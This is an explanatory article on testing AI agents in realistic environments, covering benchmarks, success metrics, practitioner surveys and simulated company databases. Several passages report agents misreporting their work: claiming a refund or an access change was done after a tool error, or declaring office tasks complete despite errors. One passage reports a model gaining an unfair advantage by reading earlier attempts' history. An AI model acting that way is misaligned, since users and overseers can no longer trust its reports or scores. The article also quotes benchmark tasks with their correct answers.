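# Evaluating AI agents in production-like environments: building realistic tests, sharing the pipelines and carrying them into products

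## Agents, test environments and the conditions of real use

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions through software tools, usually over many steps. A chatbot can explain a shop's return policy, while an agent can also look up the order, check whether the policy allows a return and issue the refund. Companies use agents in customer service, software development and office work. Before release, and often again after each change, developers test them in artificial environments such as mock shops, copies of websites and virtual computers. A mock shop differs from a working one in many ways, and these differences determine how well an agent's test score predicts its performance in real use.

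### The parts of an agent test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. The correct result is to refund only the bottle, which saves her $54.04, compared with $41.64 for the exchange.

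The model only produces text. Software called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold, gives the model the customer's message, the shop's policy and a list of tools, runs any tool call the model writes, and returns the result. Many newer harnesses connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In a successful run, the agent might find the customer by name and postcode, open the order, look up prices for the alternatives, tell her the two amounts and wait for her to agree. It would then call the return function with an order number, an item number and a payment method. The full record of messages, calls, results and errors is called the trace.

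The environment is everything the agent acts on, which here means a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, plus the customer, Mei Davis. A second language model, called the simulated user, writes her side of the conversation. It receives a private instruction that explains what she wants and describes her as sad, in debt and very brief.

A test of an agent scores the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The choice of harness can change the score substantially. In *AlphaEval*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 on 94 tasks from seven companies when run in one commercial harness, Claude Code, and 53.45 in another, Codex.

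The last part is the verifier, which checks whether the agent did the task. For the Mei Davis task, it is a short program that compares the final database with the one correct database and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent's own claim of success does not count, since an agent can announce a refund that it never issued. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes partial refunds among 507 business tasks. Its verifier checks that the order ends in the right state, that the refund exists and that no other customer or item has changed. If any check fails, the attempt fails. Many of the failed attempts in the paper's experiments ended cleanly, after valid calls that had changed records, so a clean ending is poor evidence that the agent did the task.

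When a program can't check the result, a judge model or a human expert scores it against a written rubric. Programs are fast and consistent but reject valid answers that their programmers did not foresee. Judge models handle varied answers better but need calibration against people, who are slow and expensive. Any of these graders can err. Yao and colleagues concede that their program would pass an agent that refunded the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome validity (the verifier reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task) from task validity (an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test).

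### Counting successes

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent can complete a refund on one attempt and fail at the same refund on the next. If it succeeds in three of five attempts from the same starting point, its pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, is 60%.

Two other measures describe groups of k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. With n attempts and c successes, and writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the estimates for one task are:

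- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Five attempts make ten possible pairs. Only one pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. With k = 3, pass@k is 100% and pass^k is 10%. With k = 5, pass@k is still 100% and pass^k is zero. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) worked out the estimate for pass@k and warned against the shortcut of plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. The shortcut is biased and gives 84% for the pair above, where the count gives 90%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works. Yao and colleagues added pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer, like Mei Davis, gets one attempt.

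Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs (pass@1) and passed 47.53% of tasks in all 20 runs (pass^20). If its success rate had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on fewer than one task in a thousand. Instead, it handles nearly half the tasks dependably and does badly on much of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, had a pass@1 of 51.70%. It passed 89.35% of tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 10.93% in all 20 runs, so on more than three quarters of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A shop could manage Opus's failures by sending the kinds of request it handles badly to human staff, provided the shop can tell which kinds those are. This would help little with Qwen, because its failures are spread across most of the tasks.

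### From question answering to interactive worlds

Early tests of language models paired a question with a stored answer. In 2021, Chen and colleagues instead ran model-written code against unit tests, but each of their 164 problems was still one prompt and one reply. Interactive environments for language models had often been text games, but their range widened quickly in 2023. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The best agent completed 14.41% of its 812 tasks, against 78.24% for humans. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a web shop. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problem reports from open-source software projects, and the best model fixed 1.96%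 of them. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a whole desktop computer and 369 tasks. The best agent scored 12.24%, and humans scored 72.36%. Two months later, τ-bench added a customer to talk to and a policy to follow. Its best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it solved under 25% of them in all eight of eight attempts.

Those scores are now out of date. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, but 75.7% on a version that grades more than 2,800 intermediate steps. τ-bench has also grown. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts it to Southeast Asian languages, lists corrected retail and airline tasks and later additions for telecoms, banking and voice. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis abandoned a new benchmark of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint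 because three models already scored 98% (*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026). The few remaining errors came mostly from misreading the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. Such an error lowers a spreadsheet test score by only a point or two, but when an agent is issuing a refund, it can mean a wrong amount that nobody notices until the customer complains.

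### The same refund in a toy test and in a working shop

The table sets the simplest kind of test beside an ordinary, invented day in a real shop.

| Condition | Toy test | Working shop |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The policy document states every rule | Staff also follow unwritten rules, such as leniency toward regular customers |
| Records | One consistent database | The warehouse lists the bottle as returned; the payment system does not |
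| Customer | Cooperative, with one fixed goal | Impatient, vague, liable to change her mind or leave |
| State | A reset erases every mistake | A wrong refund moves money and stays on the books |
| Attempts | One, or a handful | Thousands, each with a different person at the other end |
| Tools | Fixed for the life of the test | The payment provider changes a field or goes down |
| Cost and time | No budget and no deadline | A price per conversation and a customer waiting |

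The rows on requirements and records match what Lu and colleagues describe from their work with companies. Requests arrive as loosely worded business descriptions with constraints that outsiders cannot see, and the relevant facts are scattered across documents. Experts judge the result, and their standards shift over time, so any stored answer key can become outdated. For example, a refund that was correct in November may be wrong under the holiday policy in December.

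Simulated customers are cooperative partly by design. Li and colleagues give their simulated user a fixed objective and opening message, and let it reveal further facts only when the agent asks. This is harder for the agent than receiving everything at once, but the customer never turns hostile or changes the goal. Other designs vary the customer's personality. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, includes results on τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench with more diverse personas and 218 tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and telehealth. Simulated users can also be careless when no one designed them to be. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the features she wanted. Yao and colleagues count this as a limitation but reasonably argue that real customers do the same.

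In real use, an agent may have to deal with the results of earlier work. For example, a customer may write to a shop because a refund was left half-finished the day before. In a test, leftovers from an earlier attempt contaminate the results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from previous attempts. Xie and colleagues brought tests somewhat closer to real use by starting tasks partway through, with programs open and files in place, but every attempt at a task still begins from the same prepared state.

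Budgets can affect results even when a test's designers didn't consider them part of the test. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different amounts of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous setups. Cost also depends on the tools available. In the office tasks from Artificial Analysis, the top models scored about 2 points higher with code tools than with a browser, at a half to a third of the price.

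### Why tests stay artificial

A developer could remove most of these differences by testing on live customers. But a test must be repeatable, safe, cheap to run and gradable, and meeting each of these requirements makes it less like real use.

A test environment must first be repeatable, because otherwise nobody can compare two agents. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own copies of websites because live sites change their content without notice and block automated visitors. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment on the day of release and clearing out old data before each task. The drawback is that the tools in a frozen environment never change.

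Making tests safe also removes the lasting consequences that an agent's actions can have in real use. Xie and colleagues run every task inside a virtual machine so that an agent cannot damage the real computer, and afterwards restore the machine from a snapshot, which undoes whatever the agent did. Similarly, a mock refund moves no money.

Researchers simulate the customer because most research groups could not afford to hire people for so many conversations. In the 2024 τ-bench experiments, the agent cost $0.38 per task and the simulated user $0.23. Li and colleagues tested 18 models, each with 20 attempts at 507 tasks, which makes 10,140 conversations per model.

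The need to grade tasks probably influences what ends up in a test more than anything else. Jimenez and colleagues say tasks must be hard for models and easy to verify. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, came with tests and made at least one failing test pass. This excluded real problems that had no convenient test. Yao and colleagues designed the simplest database and policies they could, then rewrote each customer's instruction until only one final database was possible. If an instruction does not name the customer's preferred payment method, for example, the simulated user may answer differently from one attempt to the next, and the final databases will differ even though the agent did nothing wrong. The rewriting deliberately removed ambiguity, which Lu and colleagues found to be typical of production work. An agent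 can still fail by finding a solution the test's designers did not anticipate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

Only in a sandbox can developers run an agent on the same refund request twenty times from the same starting state. In a live shop the request comes once, and usually nobody has written down the right answer. Developers therefore distinguish offline evaluation, on stored or simulated tasks before release, from online evaluation, with real users afterwards. Anthropic warns that offline tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and that live monitoring finds problems only after they have reached users. An A/B experiment, which gives users one of two versions of a product at random, measures actual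 outcomes, but it takes days or weeks and covers only changes that a company is willing to ship.

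## What teams running agents in production report

Companies rarely publish how they build and test their agents, so most of what outsiders know comes from surveys and interviews with the people who do this work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full use, and six were running a pilot with real users. The main survey results cover 86 systems that respondents described as in production or in a pilot.

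Nearly all the questions were optional, and respondents could skip the second part, which contained the questions about evaluation. The study's best-known percentages are therefore based on groups of very different sizes, all much smaller than 306.

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The agent takes at most 4 steps | 47% | The same 60 |
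| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey respondents, who could tick several methods |
| A judge model checks it | 52% | The same 31 |
| The team has compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 39% | Probably the same 31 (the figure fits 12 of 31) |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team uses a model as supplied, without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |

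### Short runs along fixed paths

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of their agents' steps in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but doesn't choose the order. Six teams give their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict automated checks.

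Teams told Pan and colleagues that they keep runs short on purpose because long runs are slower and less predictable. Prototypes and research systems in the same survey more often run for tens of steps or with no limit.

The 68% figure is weaker evidence of supervision than it appears. The survey asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user, and it counted customers and even other programs as direct users. The agent handling Mei Davis's return would stop well within ten steps to tell her the two amounts and wait for her answer, but no employee would have looked at anything. The interviews provide better evidence, because teams described experts who approve an agent's suggestions before anyone acts on them. About half of the surveyed systems also serve the company's own employees, who are well placed to notice a mistake.

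Benchmarks usually measure an agent working alone, but many of these teams pair the agent with a reviewer. Pass@1 doesn't account for the reviewer, who can make a mediocre agent usable by checking carefully or miss a good agent's errors by hurrying.

### How teams judge the work

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Of 31 respondents, 23 (74%) ticked at least one method that involves people. Sixteen ticked a model-based method, and most of those used people as well. The abstract says that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey question doesn't support "primarily" because respondents could tick several methods without ranking them.

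The interviews come closer to supporting the stronger claim. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also had people review the output. Typically, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, the team would not find out when the judge was confident but wrong.

Comparisons with the old way of working are less common. Of the respondents, 39% had made one, 26% said that no alternative existed, and about a third thought there might be an alternative but had not formally compared it. Among those who had made a comparison, 83% preferred the agent. This is probably ten people out of twelve, all judging a system they had helped to build.

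Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B experiments, user feedback and monitoring instead. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material, such as test cases, logs and support tickets.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses in late 2025, seems to show more testing than Pan and colleagues found. In it, 52.4% of organizations said they test agents offline on test sets, and only 22.8% of those with agents in production said they do no evaluation. LangChain sells evaluation tools, so its respondents may be keener on testing than most, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Twenty sample questions with hand-checked answers could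 count as a "test set" in one survey but not as a "benchmark" in the other. Pan and colleagues found teams in several industries starting with a small "golden" set of questions and answers and adding to it over time.

Alongside their AlphaEval benchmark, Lu and colleagues surveyed companies about their evaluation practices. They invited 50 AI product companies connected with one startup accelerator, and 27 answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied solely on inspecting a small golden set by hand. Three had structured test data with an automated pipeline, and six had A/B testing that fed back into development.

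In 19 of the 27 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three waited for user complaints and other feedback after release. Lu and colleagues also asked how confident companies were that a new version was better after a change to the model or prompt. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence.

Unstable output was the most common technical complaint, named by 16 of the 27 companies. This instability makes a quick manual check especially unreliable. However, the companies were all young and came from a single network, and eight were still proving a concept or running an internal pilot. The survey also covered AI products in general, so some companies may not have been building agents.

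Interviews give a better idea of what informal testing involves. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who work on products built with language models, again not all of them agents. Twelve began with "vibe checks", their term for trying the system out and judging the results by feel. These checks can be fairly methodical. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded scores in a huge spreadsheet.

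Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, though several doubted the value of a thumbs-up button. One pointed out that a thumbs-down on legal research doesn't show which of many possible errors the system made. Teams learned more by watching people use the product. In one session, the model did something only roughly related to the request. The developers called it a bug, and a test they wrote would have marked the session as a failure, but the user was delighted and thought the model had done exactly what was wanted.

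### Why product teams do without benchmarks

The most common difficulty is that teams have no correct answers to compare with the agent's output. Coding agents are an exception, because a team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes. The insurance team learns of a mistake much later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Teams can write reference answers in advance, but this takes a lot of work. Regulated industries have little public data, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed months to collect and label their own.

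Confidentiality makes it harder to spread that cost. In the survey, 69% of the systems for which respondents described data handling retrieve confidential or sensitive data. A company can't easily share such data with a research group or with a competitor that has the same problem. The tasks are also very specific. One company that sells automated communication services gives each client its own tools and localized dialogue, so a test set built for one client is little help in evaluating the agent for another. The company relies on A/B experiments and client feedback instead.

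A fair baseline can be equally hard to find. One agent for human resources replaced a process in which staff and software each did part of the work, so the team had no single older system to run on the same requests. Timing the whole process would not show which part the agent had improved. Teams therefore tend to compare total time to completion, which is easy to measure but does not show whether the result was right.

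Any answer key also needs updating when requirements change, as with the shop's holiday refund policy. Model updates add more work, because teams fit their prompts, harnesses and evaluations to a particular model's behavior, and these can stop working with a newer one. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps old models running beside new ones for this reason.

Several people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues used public leaderboards to shortlist models, but none ran a comprehensive public benchmark suite on a finished product. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. These suites, such as MMLU, mostly consist of exam-style questions for a model on its own, whereas a product also includes a search system, an interface and a particular group of users. The criticism applies less to interactive tests like τ-bench, but a τ-bench score would still be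 little guide to how well an agent handles a particular shop's return policy.

Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, which researchers should support rather than try to replace. Lu and colleagues treat the lack of automated tests as a deficit to be fixed. Both views have some merit, but they concern different tasks. Trying a product by hand is a good way to discover what matters to users but a poor way to decide whether a new version is better than the previous one, which most of the 27 companies lacked confidence in doing. Many of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed wanted something more systematic, and one described the current approach as "not at all scientific".

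The obstacles above are better reasons for not relying on somebody else's benchmark than for having none. Four of the 20 teams built their own from records they already had, which suggests that the work is manageable, at least for companies with logs and support tickets. A startup without customers has no such records and can't run a useful A/B experiment either. In Lu and colleagues' survey, the companies with A/B testing were mostly those already operating at scale.

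### Who is missing from the surveys

Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, a practitioners' meetup, social media and their own professional networks. They found most interviewees through similar channels, and the interviewed teams were mainly in the Americas. People with a working agent and an interest in research were probably more likely to take part than people who had abandoned their projects.

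The study by Pan and colleagues includes only deployed systems, which weakens any advice drawn from it. They conclude that teams achieve reliability through simple, controllable designs. They may be right, but without a matching group of failed deployments, the study can't show whether short runs and human approval made these agents succeed or were just as common in failed projects.

All of these surveys also depend on what people say about their own work. A developer may report that experts review the output but not know how closely those experts read it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. They also advise against treating their percentages as fixed rates for the industry. Even if the 31 answers came from a random sample, the 74% reported for human checks would be consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 86%.

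The interviews are also dated. Teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 as the best models available to them, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. A ten-step limit that made sense for an agent built on o3 may now be needlessly tight.

### Are agents running longer unattended?

Usage data from 2026 shows people giving agents larger tasks. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. That share was 35.4% in December 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), and the share who gave it a task of more than eight hours grew from 2.1% to 25.6%.

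These figures measure the size of a task in hours of human work. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in far less time, or stop repeatedly to ask questions. The hours are also a model's estimates, based on a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). One large request is enough to count, so the share can rise simply because people use Codex more often.

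Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to the question, with data on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. So by early 2026 a small group was leaving the agent alone for much longer, while ordinary use still looked like the short runs that Pan and colleagues describe.

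New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

Claude Code is a single product used mostly by programmers, but Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers built. It used Claude to classify the calls and could not see any human review that happened later in a customer's own system. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, which give an agent the most opportunities to go wrong.

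## How simulated workplaces are built

Many product teams have no benchmark because their customer data is confidential and nobody has written down the right answers. A simulated workplace avoids both problems because its customers are invented and its builders decide in advance what the records should look like when the agent has finished. The 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues run in one such environment, Thinkingbox, which covers a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm, all fictional.

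### The definition of a task

Li and colleagues define a task as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C):

- b₀ is the initial state of the company's databases.
- g is the user's goal: an opening request, plus facts the user will give only when asked.
- T is the set of tools the agent can call.
- U is the simulated user.
- C is the set of checks, which stay hidden from the agent.

One shop task starts with an angry message from Sarah Martinez. Her order is more than two weeks late, and she wants a full refund or a large discount. In b₀, the order is a $745 stand mixer, due on September 16 and stuck at a distribution center in Nashville. The date is October 1, and she has no earlier support ticket. Her profile lists her customer segment as "bonus hunter". If the agent asks, she will give her order number and email address, which are part of g. T contains 17 tools for reading records and 16 for changing them.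 U is a small language model instructed never to invent facts, though an automatic audit flagged about 6% of its replies for unsupported or contradictory claims.

The agent also receives the shop's policy. A package stuck more than seven days past its due date counts as delayed. On orders above $500, regular customers may receive 10% compensation and "opportunist" customers 5%, while bonus hunters receive only information. The agent should therefore refuse the refund, open a ticket and leave it on hold until the carrier resolves the delivery problem. C compares the final database with that outcome.

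Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The agent changes the databases through its actions, but it sees only the messages and the results of its own tool calls. For example, it won't learn that Sarah is a bonus hunter unless it looks up her profile.

### One run, from reset to verdict

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes the six steps of a run, with code. First, the software loads the task and combines the shop's standing records with those for Sarah's case.

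Second, it creates an isolated session. A program called the session proxy starts a fresh copy of the shop's tool server and loads b₀ into it, so no ticket from an earlier attempt can carry over and many attempts can run at the same time.

The conversation comes third. In a run that Li and colleagues print in full, the agent asks Sarah for her details, looks up the order, the tracking record and her profile, and searches the policy. It tells her she can't have compensation and opens a ticket. Then it marks the ticket as solved and ends the chat with a stray fragment, "In the meantime?"

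Fourth, the software extracts the side effects, meaning the lasting changes that the agent made:

e = Δ(s₀, s_end, ρ)

Here s₀ and s_end are the states before and after the run, ρ is the trace, and Δ is the procedure that works out the changes for this task. In Sarah's case, e contains one new ticket with the status "solved". The session proxy collects this evidence through a reserved tool that the agent cannot see.

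Fifth, the checks produce a verdict:

V(x, ρ) = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Each check c is 1 if the run meets its condition and 0 if not, so one failed check makes the whole product zero. The main check computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the final database and compares it with the fingerprint of the correct one. Sarah's ticket should be on hold but isn't, so the fingerprints differ and the verdict is 0, even though the agent correctly refused the refund. Sixth, the proxy shuts the session down, even after a crash.

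The checks ignore the order of the agent's calls. An agent might search for old tickets before opening the order, or repeat a lookup after an error, and still leave the right records in the database. Microsoft argues that a test of the call sequence would reject such runs. Some required actions, such as telling a hotel guest that a quiet room is not guaranteed, don't change the database. For these, a judge model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the final reply.

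Only 30 of the 507 tasks include such a question, and none of them are in the shop, so the broken last sentence to Sarah did not affect the verdict. An agent that put her ticket on hold and then promised her a full refund would pass. Li and colleagues accept this weakness because adding a judge model to every task would make the verdicts less consistent.

Even so, the database comparison catches many failures that a reader of the chat would miss. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended cleanly after at least one call to a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. The comparison found an unintended extra change in 43% of the failed runs and a missing change in 25%.

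### Where the successes fall

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 of the 18 models, at 66.5%. It passed 241 tasks in all 20 attempts, failed 106 in all 20, and passed the remaining 160 in about 60% of attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, its chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row would be about 0.03% (0.665²⁰).

Qwen3.8-27B passed 38 tasks (7.5%) on every one of its 20 attempts. Its published pass^20 is higher, at 10.93%, because Li and colleagues estimate it by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure still counts as 0.36 of a task.

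The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 (65.36% to 58.31%), but Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

Results also vary considerably between the five companies. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.62% of runs at the shop and 8.30% at the insurer. Averaged over 14 models, the shop was the easiest workplace (58.81%) and the insurer the hardest (33.18%), possibly because models have seen more of ordinary online retail. If a score at one simulated company doesn't predict the score at another with the same software, a buyer should be cautious about using it to predict performance at a real company.

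Still, these tasks separate models that score about the same on simpler tests. Li and colleagues ran eight of the models on the 164 short programming problems from 2021, with extra test cases added, and all eight scored between 90.73% and 95.24%. On the business tasks, the same models scored between 19.31% and 66.50%.

In about 80% of failures, the trace contains a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent never recovered from. For example, an employee named Daniel asked for write access to an application he could only read. The tool returned an error because he already had some access, but the agent told him it had made the change. The 80% figure probably overstates the role of tool errors, because the classification rule checks for them first and ignores anything else that went wrong in the same run.

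### A shop with 86 records

The databases behind these tasks are tiny. The insurer's has 72 rows, and the consulting firm's, the largest of the five, has 231. The shop's has 86 rows across 22 tables, or about four per table, so an agent could read every row in a few calls.

A simulated workplace this small can't test whether an agent picks the right Sarah Martinez out of forty, notices that a search returned only the first page of results, or copes with a query that takes too long. It also contains few old or duplicate records to confuse the agent. Reviewers check that linked records match before the agent starts, so the warehouse system never lists an item as returned when the payment system shows otherwise. They also keep only tasks with one correct final state, which excludes requests that two sensible employees might settle differently.

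The requests have a more realistic origin. Li and colleagues took patterns from confidential support cases at real companies and rebuilt them with invented people and records. They don't claim that the mix of requests represents business work in general. The agents' failures are more worrying because the databases are small, which made the right record easy to find. An agent that scored 95% here might still fail to find the right record in a full-sized system.

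### Ways of building a larger workplace

Building a simulated workplace by hand is slow. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, sets its tasks in a fictional software firm with four collaboration tools. Building its 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 person-hours, or about 17 hours per task, according to *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026). People writing tasks by hand can cover almost any situation, including odd ones that fit no template. But they must also write each answer, and a later change to the workplace's records can make that answer wrong.

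Newer projects generate part or all of the workplace. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write copies of existing kinds of application. Three others generated the records of whole companies: *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) and *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026).

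| Environment | Size | What it took to build | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 175 tasks | About 3,000 person-hours | Written by hand |
| Fara-1.5 ­– Awadallah and colleagues | 6 applications | Typically 3 to 5 rounds of human review per application | A judge model reads the changed rows; lookups have stored answers |
| Era by Eon – Gruenbaum and colleagues | 83 companies with questions; copies of 66 products | An industry, a size and a seed for each further company | Computed from the finished records |
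| SynthCorp – Zhang and colleagues | 7 sets of company data, up to 1.5 million rows; 256 tasks | 21 minutes to 12 hours of computing per set | Queries checked against a hidden log |
| Argo-Bench – Tomitsuka and colleagues | 1 company, 7.5 billion rows; 210 tasks | A simulator based on 34 public datasets and reports | The simulator's hidden state |

#### Copies of applications

Awadallah and colleagues wanted training data for agents that use a web browser. On live websites, a half-trained agent can't safely log in, send an email or pay for something. So they recorded people using applications that involve such actions and gave the recordings to a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote a specification and then a copy of each application with its own database. The first version usually had buttons that did nothing and inconsistent behavior. People reviewed it, the coding agent revised it,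 and after a few rounds it behaved like the application in the recordings. The six copies cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

A language model then explores each copy and proposes tasks. For a task that changes records, the software lists the database rows that differ before and after the run, and a judge model decides whether those changes match the request. This avoids preparing a correct final database for every task, but the judge can make mistakes that a fixed comparison can't. The copies are least realistic where the recordings have gaps. If nobody opened a certain menu or triggered a certain error while being recorded, the coding agent had to guess how the application would respond.

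Mistakes in such an environment matter more when it is used for training, because a model rewarded for wrong results will learn to produce them. Thinkingbox is also used for both testing and training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks separate from the benchmark, and its pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

#### A company from a seed

Gruenbaum and colleagues generate a company from its industry, size, business model and list of applications, plus a random seed. The same seed always produces the same company. The program creates employees first, then customers, then the deals, calls and support tickets that connect them. Each simulated product displays its own part of the same data, so the sales and support systems refer to the same customers.

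The software computes each answer from the finished records, so each new simulated company has a full answer key without hand labeling. But a correct answer can still be impossible for an agent to find. One early question linked recorded calls to customer contacts through an internal identifier that users of the call system can't see. Gruenbaum and colleagues caught this by retrieving each fact through the tools an agent would use.

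The developers also tried to measure realism. Their scorecard, which runs from 0 to 100, tests, for example, whether a few large customers produce most of the tickets and whether calls fall within working hours. A separate detector checks for signs of generated data, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. Over several rounds of revision, the average score of 23 companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of records with such signs fell from 55.2% to zero. But the developers used the same scorecard and detector to decide what to fix. They held out one seed to check that the improvements weren't limited to particular companies, but that can't reveal unrealistic features that neither tool tests for. They concede that their template-based text lacks the variety of human writing and that a stronger detector might recognize it.

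The biggest drawback is that agents can only read the data. An agent could report that Sarah's ticket is open but couldn't put it on hold. The published comparison is also small for a system that can produce questions so easily. It tested nine models on 33 questions, and only three of the 36 pairs of models differed reliably.

#### A company with a history

Zhang and colleagues, at Google, simulate the events that create a company's records. In their example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day. This event produces a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new table with blanks for the first two days, and a memo about the new menu. These records are consistent because they come from the same event. A language model designs the events, and the software builds each one from a fixed set of 12 basic operations, such as creating a table or writing a document.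 A log, hidden from the agents under test, records every operation and the reason for it.

Evaluators can use the log to settle disputes that they can't settle from the final database alone. One question about a large retail chain asked for the number of Bronze loyalty members on August 21. The first version of the answer key gave 880, as did Claude Opus 5.5 in all 12 runs. The log showed that the company had overwritten everyone's loyalty level on August 26. An older table preserved the earlier levels, which gave the right answer of 826. A person looking only at the current table would probably have approved the wrong key.

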